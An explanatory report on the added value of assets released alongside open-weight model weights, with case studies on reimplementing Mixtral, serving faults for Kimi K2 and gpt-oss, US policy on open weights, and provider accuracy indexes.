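# What model code, model cards and usage guidance add to released model weights

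## What a model release contains and how to measure what each part adds

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a procedure for calculating with them. During training, a program runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The developer then saves the weights in files. Some developers keep these files private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others, including Meta, Google and Mistral, have posted the weights of some of their models for anyone to download. These are called open-weight models.

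Developers seldom release model weights alone. The download page may also hold code, small settings files, a description of the model, instructions for running it and legal terms. A fully open release also includes the training data and training code. Downstream developers (people who build on a model that someone else trained) and the developer deciding what to post both have a practical reason to ask how much these parts help someone who already has the weights.

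### What weights do by themselves

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) includes a guide to the components of an AI model. One column lists what access to each component lets people do, and the entry for trained weights begins "Alone, nothing".

A file of weights holds numbers but not the calculation that uses them. Suppose a toy model has two weights, 3 and 2. Multiplying an input of 5 by the first weight and then adding the second gives 17, while adding the first weight and then multiplying by the second gives 16. Nobody can tell from the two numbers alone which procedure the developer used. A large language model has billions of weights, and its procedure, called the architecture, runs through many layers of calculation in a fixed order. Real weight files usually label their blocks of numbers, which helps an expert begin to work out the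 architecture. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties nonprofit, points out that programmers can examine a model's source code but cannot directly read its weights. CDT (2024) describes the weights as essentially a huge database of relationships between the pieces of text in the training data.

According to the guide, anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model, or fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose), with very little computing power.

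### The parts of a release

The table below lists what a developer may publish with the weights. The last column gives the matching entry from the component guide, if there is one.

| Part | What it is | What it lets a holder of the weights do | Entry in the component guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A small file of architecture settings, such as the number of layers and their width | Set up the right calculation and load the weights into it | Under architecture: with the weights, anyone can run or fine-tune the model |
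| Tokenizer | The rules and vocabulary that cut text into numbered pieces, called tokens | Give the model text in the units it learned from, and turn its output back into text | None |
| Chat template | The exact text format, with special tokens, in which the model received conversations and tool calls during training | Lay out a conversation the way the training did | None |
| Inference code | The program that loads the weights and produces outputs | Run the model without writing that program | Use the model directly; learn to run it efficiently and build it into products |
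| Training code | The program that adjusted the weights | Train the same design again or carry on training it | Rebuild the architecture and train it from start to finish |
| Recipe | The training code plus the data mixture, the order of the stages and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment) | Repeat or vary the developer's training | For hyperparameters: skip an expensive search for good values |
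| Training data | The text, images or other material the model learned from | Check what went into the model; with code and enough computers, train on it again | Much the same |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved at points during training | Study how the model changed, or branch off from an earlier stage | Run or fine-tune partly trained versions |
| Model card | A document on intended uses, training, test results and limitations | Judge whether the model suits a purpose | None of its own |
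| Usage guidance | Instructions on running or adapting the model well, including sampling settings, which govern how the next token is picked | Get good results with less trial and error | None |
| Acceptable-use policy (AUP) | A text stating what users may not do with the model | Know which uses the developer forbids | None |
| Licence | The legal terms for using, changing and passing on the model | Use the model with permission | None; the authors set licensing aside |

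The guide also lists things that no download page can fully supply. One is tacit knowledge, which is what a lab's engineers know but have never written down. Seger and colleagues describe it as often very helpful and sometimes necessary for training advanced models.

The guide is a set of expert judgements. Seger and colleagues did not test what people manage with and without each component, and they call the guide a start on a much larger project. It is strongest on training and weakest on documents and the small files that sit between the user's text and the model, which is where half of the rows above are empty. In the main text, Seger and colleagues write that publishing the best hyperparameters would make an already trained model "more capable". In the guide, they claim only that the values let people train more efficiently. The narrower claim is the right one for someone who has finished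 weights, because training hyperparameters do nothing for a finished model until somebody trains it again.

Usage guidance is easy to confuse with usage policy because developers often publish them together. Meta wrote in 2024 that it released weights along with model cards, user guides and an Acceptable Use Policy, all subject to its licence. Guidance can change how well the model works. For example, a user who ignores advice on sampling settings may get repetitive or muddled text. A policy can only change what people choose to do with the model, or what a court or a hosting company does to them afterwards, so ignoring a ban on writing malware breaches the terms but doesn't change the model's output.

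### Measuring what a part adds

The added value of an asset, such as the inference code, is the difference between what two people can achieve when both have the weights but only one has the asset. The two have the same skills, computers and internet connection, and the person without the asset does whatever is sensible to make up for the lack, whether that is rebuilding it, finding a copy elsewhere or going without.

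In symbols, let W be the weights, let a be the asset, and let U be the worth of what a person can do with a given set of things, minus what it costs in time and computing. Then

added value of a = U(W + a) − U(W).

U(W) already includes the best workaround. In an invented example, a firm expects $10,000 of benefit from running a certain model, and an engineer can write equivalent inference code in a day for $500. Without the developer's code, the firm still ends up with $9,500. The developer's code therefore adds $500, even though the firm would get nothing with no inference code at all.

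The same file can be worth much more under different figures. If the architecture is so unusual that working it out would cost $12,000, the firm gives up, U(W) is zero, and the developer's code adds the full $10,000. If the engineer's version runs but a subtle mistake reduces the value of its answers to $8,000, the developer's code adds $2,500, which is the $500 cost of the engineer's work plus the $2,000 lost to the mistake. An asset can never add more than an equally good substitute would cost, even if the model can't run without it.

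Inference code for ordinary models is close to the $500 case, judging by Seger and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that downstream developers can easily write it, that ChatGPT could generate it, and that it need not match the developer's original. After one engineer has posted a working version, the next firm pays almost nothing for it, so the added value of the developer's own code can fall within days of a release.

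Money is convenient for an example, but hardly anyone records it. Three other quantities are easier to observe, and different assets affect different ones.

- Time and compute saved. This suits anything that people could rebuild with effort, such as code, or good hyperparameters that they would otherwise have to search for.
- Quality reached. Here the comparison is between the two people's results after both have made a reasonable effort. It matters most where a substitute is imperfect and the person using it may not notice.
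- Decisions changed. A model card may save no computing and leave every output as it was, and still lead a hospital to pick another model because the developer never tested this one on medical questions.

How much each part adds depends on which two people are compared. One page of instructions may save a beginner a week but an expert only ten minutes. Hugging Face, the company that runs the most widely used site for sharing models, notes that weights can be available yet unusable for people who lack the computers or skills to host a model.

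What a part adds also depends on what else is in the release. Repeating the training, for example, requires both the training data and the training code. Either may add little to that task by itself, while the two together add a great deal if the holder can pay for the computers. So the values that parts add individually do not sum to the value of the whole release.

Training data is the clearest example of an asset that adds a lot to a release even though nobody needs it to run or fine-tune the model. It also can't be rebuilt from the weights. CDT gives the example of LAION, an image dataset used to train both open and closed models. Researchers discovered child sexual abuse material in it, which they could not have done had the dataset been private.

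### How the US government asked the question in 2024

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that called for a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, was responsible for the report. When it announced a public consultation the following February, NTIA (2024) called weights "the core component of AI systems". Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) also mentions training data, code and "other elements" as components of a model. NTIA asked how the benefits of open weights change when the training data or source code is available too (question 3e), and it asked the same about risks (question 2a). It also invited people to name any other component that would change the risks or benefits (question 4).

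In reply to 3e, Meta said the benefits of adding data and code are "hard to categorically assess" because they depend heavily on privacy, business needs and the safeguards in place. It thought that publishing code with weights can help security and safety, but that also publishing the data might let determined and well-resourced people extract personal information from the model. Its answer to question 4 referred readers back to 3e. Elsewhere in the submission, Meta said that fine-tuning does not require the training data and that developers should share such data less routinely. It is right about fine-tuning, but it was also arguing for developers to keep the choice of what to release, and its reply leaves out most of the reasons people other than fine-tuners want the data.

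Hugging Face filled in much of that. It answered that access to training data brings "substantial additional benefits" for research, rights and safety, and listed studies that depend on this access, covering how much a model memorises, what hateful material it absorbed and what the developer's filtering did. It answered question 4 by naming process and documentation as the assets people overlook. Its examples were model cards, datasheets (the equivalent for datasets) and the "Governance Card" of BigCode, an open project to build a code-writing model. That card records funding, the main design choices and what the project paid its annotators. Hugging Face argued that such information helps people assess whether a model is usable for a given purpose. It is plausible that documentation changes decisions in this way, but neither company quantified any of these differences.

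According to CDT's submission, an auditor who has the weights can look inside a model as well as test its answers. Material about how the developer built the model lets the auditor do a further kind of check, which CDT calls "outside the box".

After receiving 332 comments, NTIA concluded in *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of its report, that the availability of weights alone "may be insufficient" to bring significant and lasting benefits. Benefits seemed more likely where other components, such as training data and architecture, were also available, along with computers, skilled people and research funding. The chapter's notes quote several commenters who made similar points. Engine said that detailed documentation and licence restrictions can both affect how useful a model is to startups. The Alliance for Trust in AI doubted that weights alone give users enough information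 to change much of what they can do.

This only loosely supports the idea that the other assets matter. NTIA relied on comments and published research, and it listed documents, data and hardware together without estimating what each contributes. One work quoted in the notes finds that the cost of computing is a significant barrier to reusing even the most open systems, so some of the shortfall NTIA described would remain even if developers published everything.

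NTIA used a comparison much like the one above. Its *Background* chapter defines marginal risks and benefits as those that open weights add to what closed models and other technologies already bring, and it counts only what future releases would add to the weights already in circulation. NTIA's baseline is a world without open weights, whereas the baseline for added value is a person who already has the weights. The agency admitted that its test was difficult to apply on current evidence.

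NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

Official positions have since moved, mainly on the weights. In July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), 32 companies and industry groups, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face, asked US policymakers to support open-weight models and avoid premature restrictions. The following month, the White House showed AI companies a framework for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models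 would be exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the exemption covers models made by US companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. But later in August, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-weight AI was missing from a White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Lobbying continued into December, when *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported an appeal by the Business Software Alliance.

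Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that open-weight models, though currently exempt, might still face review later if their capabilities advance sharply. The article describes an open-weight model as one whose developer publishes the weights but need not publish the training data, full code or training process. By that description, the exemption covers US developers that publish only the weights as well as those that also publish the training data and process.

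## Getting the model to run without the developer's code

A developer that publishes only the weights leaves other people to write the inference code. Programmers had to do this in December 2023, when the French company Mistral AI released only the weights of its language model Mixtral 8x7B. Mistral later published the architecture, so the programmers' early guesses can now be checked against it.

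### What a programmer can read from the file

A weight file contains labelled blocks of numbers called tensors. A tensor's name usually indicates its layer and role, and its shape is its number of rows and columns.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feedforward block processes each token separately. Mixtral has eight feedforward blocks in each layer instead of one. A small tensor called the router scores these eight "experts" for each token, and the model uses only those with the best scores. This design, called a mixture of experts, lets a model have many weights while using only some of them for each token.

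The settings that Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, published for the model correspond to the following features of the file.

| In the file | What a programmer learns |
|---|---|
| An input tensor of 32,000 by 4,096 | The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and the model represents each one with 4,096 numbers |
| Layer names numbered 0 to 31 | There are 32 layers |
| A router tensor with 8 rows in every layer | There are 8 experts per layer |
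| Three tensors per expert, each with sides of 4,096 and 14,336 | Each expert works with 14,336 numbers internally, probably in a common three-part design called SwiGLU |
| Attention tensors with 4,096 rows and others with 1,024 | Attention uses a well-known memory-saving layout |

The shapes also show that nothing large was missing from the download. Multiplying them out gives 46.7 billion weights. At two bytes each, these take up 93.4 billion bytes, or 87 gigabytes if a gigabyte means 2³⁰ bytes. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reported the same download size, 87GB, in *Mixtral of experts*.

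Other settings can't be determined from the shapes. The file holds all eight experts however many the model uses per token. The right number is two, so the model uses about 12.9 billion weights to process each token, compared with 7.2 billion if it used one expert. The number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step, is also unclear from the shapes, because 4,096 rows could be 32 heads of 128 rows or 64 heads of 64.

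How the model handles word order is even harder to work out without the developer's code. Mixtral keeps track of it by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle that grows with a token's position in the text. Each attention head has 64 pairs, numbered from 0, and pair *i* turns by θ^(−i/64) radians per token, where θ is a constant that the developer chose before training. Mixtral's θ is 1,000,000, but many earlier models used 10,000. Pair 32 should turn by 0.001 radians per token, but with the older constant it turns by 0.01. For two tokens 1,000 positions apart, the correct rotation is 1 radian, and the older constant gives 10 radians, more than one and a half full turns.

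### How a wrong guess shows itself

Some mistakes in reimplementing a model are obvious. If a programmer gets the width of a layer wrong, the tensor shapes don't match and the program stops with an error. Rotary position embeddings rotate pairs of numbers, and some models pair neighbours while others pair numbers half a head's width apart. If the program uses the wrong pairing, it computes attention incorrectly and the output is gibberish.

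A wrong θ is less obvious because the error in the angles grows with the distance between tokens. The model may produce reasonable text for short prompts but not for long ones. An error can also go unnoticed on short text if the program uses sliding-window attention, which limits how far back each token can attend, in a model trained without it. The output doesn't change until the text is longer than the window.

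The order of two operations can be harder to catch than any of these. Mixtral's router produces eight scores. Softmax turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1 by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The program could pick the top two scores and then apply softmax, or apply softmax to all eight and then pick the top two.

Suppose the two best experts score 2 and 1, and the other six score 0. Picking the top two before applying softmax gives them shares of 0.73 and 0.27. Applying softmax first gives them 0.46 and 0.17, because the rest goes to the six unused experts. Both versions choose the same experts and mix them in the same proportion, but the second shrinks their combined output to 63% of its proper size, and a similar reduction happens in all 32 layers. The model can still write fluent text, so a person reading a few answers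 may not notice the error.

### The Mixtral release

Mistral posted a torrent link without explanation on 8 December 2023. A torrent is a download that users pass among themselves. An AI consultant told VentureBeat (2023) that the company was known for releasing models "without any paper, blog, code or press release".

The torrent contained one very large weight file and a tokenizer file. It almost certainly also contained a small settings file, because a Reddit post that VentureBeat quoted the same day gave the number of experts per token as two, which nobody could have worked out from the shapes of the weights. The post also repeated rumours that GPT-4 used two experts per token, so the number may have been a guess. If programmers had a settings file, they had less to reconstruct than the phrase "bare torrent" suggests.

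Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for paying customers, was probably the first to get Mixtral working. According to *Mixtral 8x7B on Fireworks*, this took four hours and was done by "reverse-engineering parameter names". Its engineers shared the code and put the model on the company's platform that evening. The claim to be first is the company's own, but it fits with *Mixtral 7b 8 Expert*, the download page for a rival version by the open-source community DiscoResearch. The page's author thanks Dmytro Dzhulgakov, a co-founder of Fireworks, for an early implementation that helped in finding a working setup.

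The change log of DiscoResearch's *mixtral-7b-8expert* (2023) shows a first upload on 8 December and several corrections to the code and settings on 9 December. AI News' *The Mixtral Rush* (2023), a digest of online discussion, described the community building its version overnight. Mistral AI's own account, *Mixtral of experts* (2023), came on Monday 11 December. By then the company had also submitted code to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. For this model, the developer's code saved competent programmers a few hours of work and everyone else a wait of at most three days.

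One of the corrections of 9 December concerned the order of softmax and selection. The first version of DiscoResearch's code applied softmax before selecting the top two experts. In *Update modeling_moe_mistral.py*, group member bjoernp proposed selecting them first. The programmer who wrote the original line replied that it followed an existing open-source router, and added, "Not sure which one is correct." DiscoResearch settled the matter by running tests. The model's score rose from 80.2% to 82.4% on WinoGrande (puzzles about what a word refers to) and from 63.1% to 66.4% on ARC Challenge (school science questions). On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it rose from 44.1% to 48.6%.

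The new order was right. Jiang and colleagues gave the formula the following month, and it picks the experts first and applies softmax afterwards. Before then, a user had complained that the model had become duller and worse at riddles since the update. In response, bjoernp offered an alternative version with the old order restored, even though the group already had test scores and the right order in its code. That version also contained a new error, which gave the experts memory that the program had not yet filled in, instead of the numbers representing the text. Mistral could have prevented the return to the wrong order by publishing a single line of code or a formula.

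### Comparing the early versions with the official scores

If the early programmers had made serious mistakes, their versions should have scored worse than Mistral's. The table gives percentages for DiscoResearch's version, after the softmax correction, and for *MixtralKit*, an experimental version connected with the OpenCompass model-testing project. It also includes both sets of results that Jiang and colleagues reported, which came from different test settings.

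| Test | DiscoResearch | *MixtralKit* | Jiang and colleagues, comparison with GPT-3.5 | Jiang and colleagues, comparison with Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 71.7 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 86.6 | 82.0 | 86.7 | 84.4 |
| WinoGrande | 82.4 | not given | 81.2 | 77.2 |
| ARC Challenge | 66.4 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 59.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.1 | 65.7 | 58.4 | 74.4 |
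| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | not given | 32.3 | not given | 40.2 |

On most tests, the two official columns differ more from each other than either early version differs from the nearer official column. Mistral's ARC Challenge score was 85.8% with 25 worked examples in the prompt and 59.7% with none. Its GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 74.4% when the prompt had eight examples instead of five and the answer was chosen by majority vote over eight attempts. Anyone comparing a home-made version with published scores would miss the two to five points that DiscoResearch lost to the softmax mistake, because the test setup can change scores by much more. DiscoResearch could see the loss only because it ran the same tests on both versions of its code.

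*MixtralKit* partly gets around this by also testing Mistral 7B, an older model whose inference code Mistral had already published. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, *MixtralKit* scored Mixtral 5.4 points below the official figure, but it also scored Mistral 7B 6.0 points too low, so the test settings are the likely cause. On HumanEval, Mistral 7B came out 1.2 points above its official score, while Mixtral came out 7.9 points below, a shortfall of 13 of the test's 164 problems. That shortfall could come from a fault in the new code or from a prompt that happened to suit the smaller model, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

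### When inference code is easy to write

Mixtral supports Seger and colleagues' claim that downstream developers can easily write inference code, but it was a favourable case. According to Jiang and colleagues, it has the same architecture as Mistral 7B except for the experts. Another early version, *mixtral inference*, is largely adapted from the published Mistral 7B code. Open-source code for routers also existed. The people who finished in four hours were also specialists who wrote inference code for a living.

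Many later models are equally familiar in design. Raschka, a researcher who maintains a comparison of language-model architectures (last updated in April 2026), notes how structurally similar models remained from GPT-2 in 2019 to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4. A programmer with working code for one of these models usually has most of the code for the next.

The claim is weaker for models with unusual parts. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, caps certain values inside its experts at 7. It also limits attention in some layers to the last 128 tokens and stretches its position encoding by a factor of 32 to handle long texts. None of these choices changes the shape of a tensor. OpenAI also stored most of the weights in a compressed format that uses four bits per number and a shared scale for each block of numbers, so a programmer who doesn't know the format can't recover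 the right values. Without the details OpenAI published, outsiders would have had many more guesses to test than the Mixtral programmers did.

Developers can also make mistakes when they implement new kinds of attention. In November 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, corrected the demonstration code for its model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The model encodes position by rotating pairs of numbers, and one part of its new attention mechanism needed the numbers paired differently from the rest of the model. The code had used the wrong pairing there, so any faithful copy of it had the same error. DeepSeek warned that the error might have made the model perform worse.

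Mistral's files also had faults. On 14 December 2023, in *Update config.json*, Mistral team member TimeRobber (2023) added a line to Mixtral's official settings, explaining that the model "Doesn't use sliding window attention". In its *Model Card for Mixtral-8x7B*, Mistral AI invites outsiders to fix Hugging Face's tokenizer so that it matches Mistral's exactly. Using the developer's code is better than guessing, but a careful user still has to test it.

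Getting a model to run is also much easier than getting it to run efficiently. *mixtral inference* needs about 100GB of graphics memory and assumes a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). DiscoResearch's version and Dzhulgakov's put whole experts on separate GPUs, according to LLaMA2-Accessory's *mixtral 8x7b*, a guide to running and fine-tuning the model. This is simple to program, but a GPU sits idle whenever the router picks none of its experts. The guide describes an alternative that gives every GPU a slice of every expert. Fireworks spent several more days on performance and reached 175 tokens per second, using its existing software and custom kernels, which are small programs optimized for a particular chip. For a company with many users, such performance improvements provide most of the value of good inference code. This is presumably why Mistral contributed its code to vLLM,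 where it could use fast kernels that already existed for mixtures of experts.

### Coding agents and the value of reference outputs

By late 2026, coding agents, AI systems that write, run and fix programs with little supervision, routinely finish programming jobs that would take an expert several hours. Writing the code for a model like Mixtral is a job of about that size, and there are plenty of published examples to adapt. A first draft used to take an expert an afternoon, and an agent can now probably produce one for a modest computing bill. This is an inference from how well agents program in general, not from timed trials of agents bringing models to new software. It is least certain for models with new attention mechanisms or custom kernels, which have less existing code to adapt.

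An agent can't tell from the weights alone whether its program runs the model correctly. It could write both versions of Mixtral's router in seconds, and both would run and produce good English. To choose between them, it needs reference outputs, which are a few prompts with the exact numbers the developer's program produced for them. The most useful numbers are the model's scores for every possible next token. If the new program's scores match, apart from tiny rounding differences, the agent has reproduced the calculation for that prompt. If they don't, it can change one guess at a time and try again.

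Mixtral produces 32,000 scores for each position in a text. At four bytes each, the scores for a 100-token prompt take up about 13 megabytes, compared with 87 gigabytes for the weights. The developer could also include each layer's outputs, about half a megabyte per token, so that an agent could see where a calculation first goes wrong. The prompts have to be varied. Short prompts alone would have missed the sliding-window error in Mistral's settings, which affects only long texts.

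For the firm in the earlier invented example, the engineer's time cost $500 and a subtle mistake in the code cost $2,000. Coding agents reduce the first cost, but they do little to reduce the second unless they have reference outputs to check their code against. For familiar architectures, a small file of these outputs may therefore now add more than the developer's code does.

Someone who has working code and can run it gains little from a ready-made set of reference outputs, because they can produce their own. But Mixtral needs about 100GB of graphics memory, and many people who want to adapt a model to a smaller computer or a different brand of chip can't run the original. Mistral was already selling access to its own copy of Mixtral on 11 December 2023, under the name mistral-small. Such access is only a partial substitute for running the original, because comparing written answers is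 a much cruder test than comparing the scores behind them.

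## Getting the behaviour the model was trained for: templates, settings and serving instructions

A model may perform far below its ability even when the inference code reproduces its calculation exactly. Other software assembles the text that the model receives and turns the scores it produces into words. If either step differs from what the developer did, the answers get worse. Many users of open-weight models encounter this problem through a provider, a company that runs the weights on its own machines and sells access.

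### What has to match

A language model continues a text, so software has to turn a conversation into a single prompt before the model can reply. The chat template that does this is usually a short program stored with the tokenizer's settings. It uses special tokens to mark where each message starts and ends and who wrote it. The tokenizer's vocabulary lists these tokens but not the order in which training used them, so someone without the template has to guess the order.

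The last few tokens of the prompt matter especially because the model's reply continues from them. Here are two possible endings for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI.

| Prompt | What it ends with |
|---|---|
| Correct | The user's message, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the word "assistant", and a marker after which the reply begins |
| Malformed | The user's message, with nothing after it |

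Given the malformed ending, the model has no sign that a reply should start, and it may simply write more of the conversation.

Sampling settings apply at the other end of the calculation. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score z_i. The program divides the scores by the temperature, T, and applies softmax to get each token's probability:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

A second setting, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen total, and drops the rest. Suppose three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, and top-p is 0.95. At a temperature of 1.0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the program keeps all three. At 0.6, they are 82%, 15% and 3%, so the first two add up to 97% and the program drops the third.

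Moonshot recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for its reasoning models. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong sampling settings caused a significant share of the odd test scores that users reported after one of these models, K2 Thinking, was released. Moonshot's own service now enforces the right values, but this doesn't help people who run the weights elsewhere. Settings don't always have a large effect. The research group Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss model on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 hard science questions. The model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

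Output limits matter most for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. If the provider's limit cuts the model off before it reaches an answer, the user gets none. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs an output limit above 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA-Diamond, and some providers allowed less.

The fourth thing to match is numerical precision. Providers often store weights with fewer bits per number, which saves memory but introduces rounding errors. OpenAI released gpt-oss already compressed, after training the models further in that form so they could adapt to the rounding. Providers that compress finished weights usually skip this extra training.

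### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Kimi K2 has a reputation for good tool calling, in which a model writes a structured request for other software to carry out, such as a web search. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the model on vLLM, the open-source serving program, and tested it with 4,000 test requests that Moonshot had published. The test checks whether the model calls a tool when it should and whether the call is valid, meaning software can read it and it fits the declared format of an available tool.

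| | Moonshot's own service | vLLM, first run | vLLM, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses registered as tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

On the first run, most of the missing calls were not recognised as calls. To find out why, the engineer built each prompt outside vLLM with Kimi's own tokenizer code and sent vLLM the finished text. Most of the failures disappeared, so the problem was in how vLLM filled in the template.

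Kimi's template adds the correct ending only if the serving program passes it the `add_generation_prompt` parameter. As a security measure, vLLM passes only the parameters that a tokenizer's code lists by name. Kimi's code accepted this one through a catch-all for unlisted parameters, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. Every prompt then had the malformed ending, which would have harmed ordinary chat as well as tool calls. Moonshot fixed this by listing the parameter in its settings file. The engineer also submitted a change to vLLM to make it pass standard template parameters.

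A second fault affected conversations that already contained a tool call. The message that makes a call often has no other text, so its content is an empty string. vLLM converts that string into a list with one empty text item, but Kimi's template was written to handle only a string and copied the list into the prompt as literal text. The model received `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]` where there should have been nothing. Moonshot changed the template to handle both forms.

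The third fault was in the tool call IDs. In Kimi K2's format, an ID includes the tool's name and a number, as in `functions.search:2`, but the model sometimes left out the prefix and wrote `search:2`. vLLM's parser, the code that finds tool calls in the output, looked for the full stop and discarded otherwise valid calls whose IDs lacked one. Moonshot's engineers explained that the model tends to copy the style of earlier IDs in the conversation, which may come from a different system. Moonshot's service renames all of these IDs before the model receives them, but vLLM did not. Moonshot advised users to rename them too, and the engineer proposed a more tolerant parser. Fixing the first two faults had already made the wrong IDs much rarer.

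vLLM gives two figures for valid calls after the repairs. The text says 971, with 316 invalid calls, while the table of results says 1,007, with 318 invalid. The totals differ as well (1,287 and 1,325), so the figures probably come from separate runs. They amount to 76% and 78% of Moonshot's count, up from 17% on the first run.

By then the model was attempting at least as many calls as on Moonshot's service, but about a quarter of them were invalid. Some named a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available, such as an image generator. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token the model writes in a call that doesn't fit one of the tools in the current request. vLLM had no equivalent, and Moonshot's engineers were working with the project to add one. The engineer didn't count how many of the invalid calls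 the Enforcer would have stopped, so its share of the remaining gap is unknown. Moonshot's score of zero errors was achieved with the Enforcer, so the weights alone shouldn't be expected to match it.

Moonshot made the repairs by editing small text files and left the weights unchanged, so anyone who had already downloaded the model needed only the new versions of those files. Moonshot had published a template from the start, but the failure came from the combination of that template's rules and a deliberate security policy in vLLM.

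### Format and settings in gpt-oss

OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on its own format, harmony. Besides marking who wrote each message, harmony separates the model's output into channels: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for tool calls and "final" for the answer that users see. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that deploying the models properly is "critical" and that, for example, software should remove the reasoning behind past answers from later prompts.

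The model card's rule that old reasoning should be deleted has an easily missed exception for tool use. *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025) explains that when a model calls a tool in the middle of its reasoning, the software must feed the reasoning back in until the model reaches its final answer. Deleting it sooner breaks tool use. The most common interface for chat models makes this harder because it has no agreed field for reasoning. Some programs call the field `reasoning` and others `reasoning_content`, so reasoning can get lost between two programs that each work correctly. Losses of this general kind can be large. Epoch AI relays a report from the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of tool use in customer service, through MiniMax's own interface than through the common one.

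Reasoning effort is also set in the gpt-oss prompt. A line such as "Reasoning: high" controls how much reasoning the model writes. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high.

*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a test from the month of the release, in which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis asked providers for high effort on the same competition. Six hosted services had a median score of 93.3%, but Microsoft Azure had 80.0%. A Microsoft employee confirmed that Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium. Anyone with the model card could have guessed this, because Azure's score matched OpenAI's published figure for medium effort. Azure's score rose to 93.3% within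 days of the fix.

Epoch AI later found a similar fault in requests sent to Amazon's service through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. Amazon's service didn't receive the right setting, and gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index, a regular measure of such differences, on 4 August 2026. The index compares the test scores of an endpoint, which is one provider's running copy of a model, with those of a reference copy that Artificial Analysis runs itself from the official weights. The reference copy uses the developer's recommended precision and serving instructions, and Artificial Analysis publishes the full commands for starting it.

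The index has three parts: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 hard academic questions, and 25 questions that each require reading about 100,000 tokens of documents. Artificial Analysis repeats each test several times and averages the results. If T, H and L are an endpoint's scores on the three tests, then

index = 100 × (T/T_ref + H/H_ref + L/L_ref) / 3

where "ref" marks the reference's scores. An endpoint counts as equal to the reference if the difference between them is within the statistical uncertainty of both.

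At launch, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on tool calling, while the reference scored 37%. Artificial Analysis attributed the gap to differences in how providers read and format tool calls. The reference score is low because Artificial Analysis chose mostly difficult tasks. On the academic questions, the GLM-5.2 endpoints with the lowest output limits scored at most half as high as the reference, because the limits cut off the model's reasoning.

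The overall index can hide losses like these. An endpoint that scored 22% on tool calling but matched the reference on everything else would still have an index of 86. A customer whose product depends on tool calls needs the separate scores.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had far fewer problems, and most of its endpoints were statistically equal to the reference. The nine endpoints in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Reasoning, Max Effort) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* scored between 97% and 107% of the reference score, with DeepSeek's own service scoring highest. An endpoint can beat the reference by chance or because its provider runs the model in a better way than the published instructions describe.

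Scores for gpt-oss-120b have since improved a little. They ranged from 70% to 101% in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, which dates from around the launch of the index, and from 78% to 104% in Artificial Analysis' later *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. Eleven of the 12 providers on both lists scored higher in the later one. Changes to the test may account for part of the increase, since Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* records that the company corrected two answers in the long-document test and ran it more times. Google's endpoint still scored 78% more than a year after OpenAI released the model.

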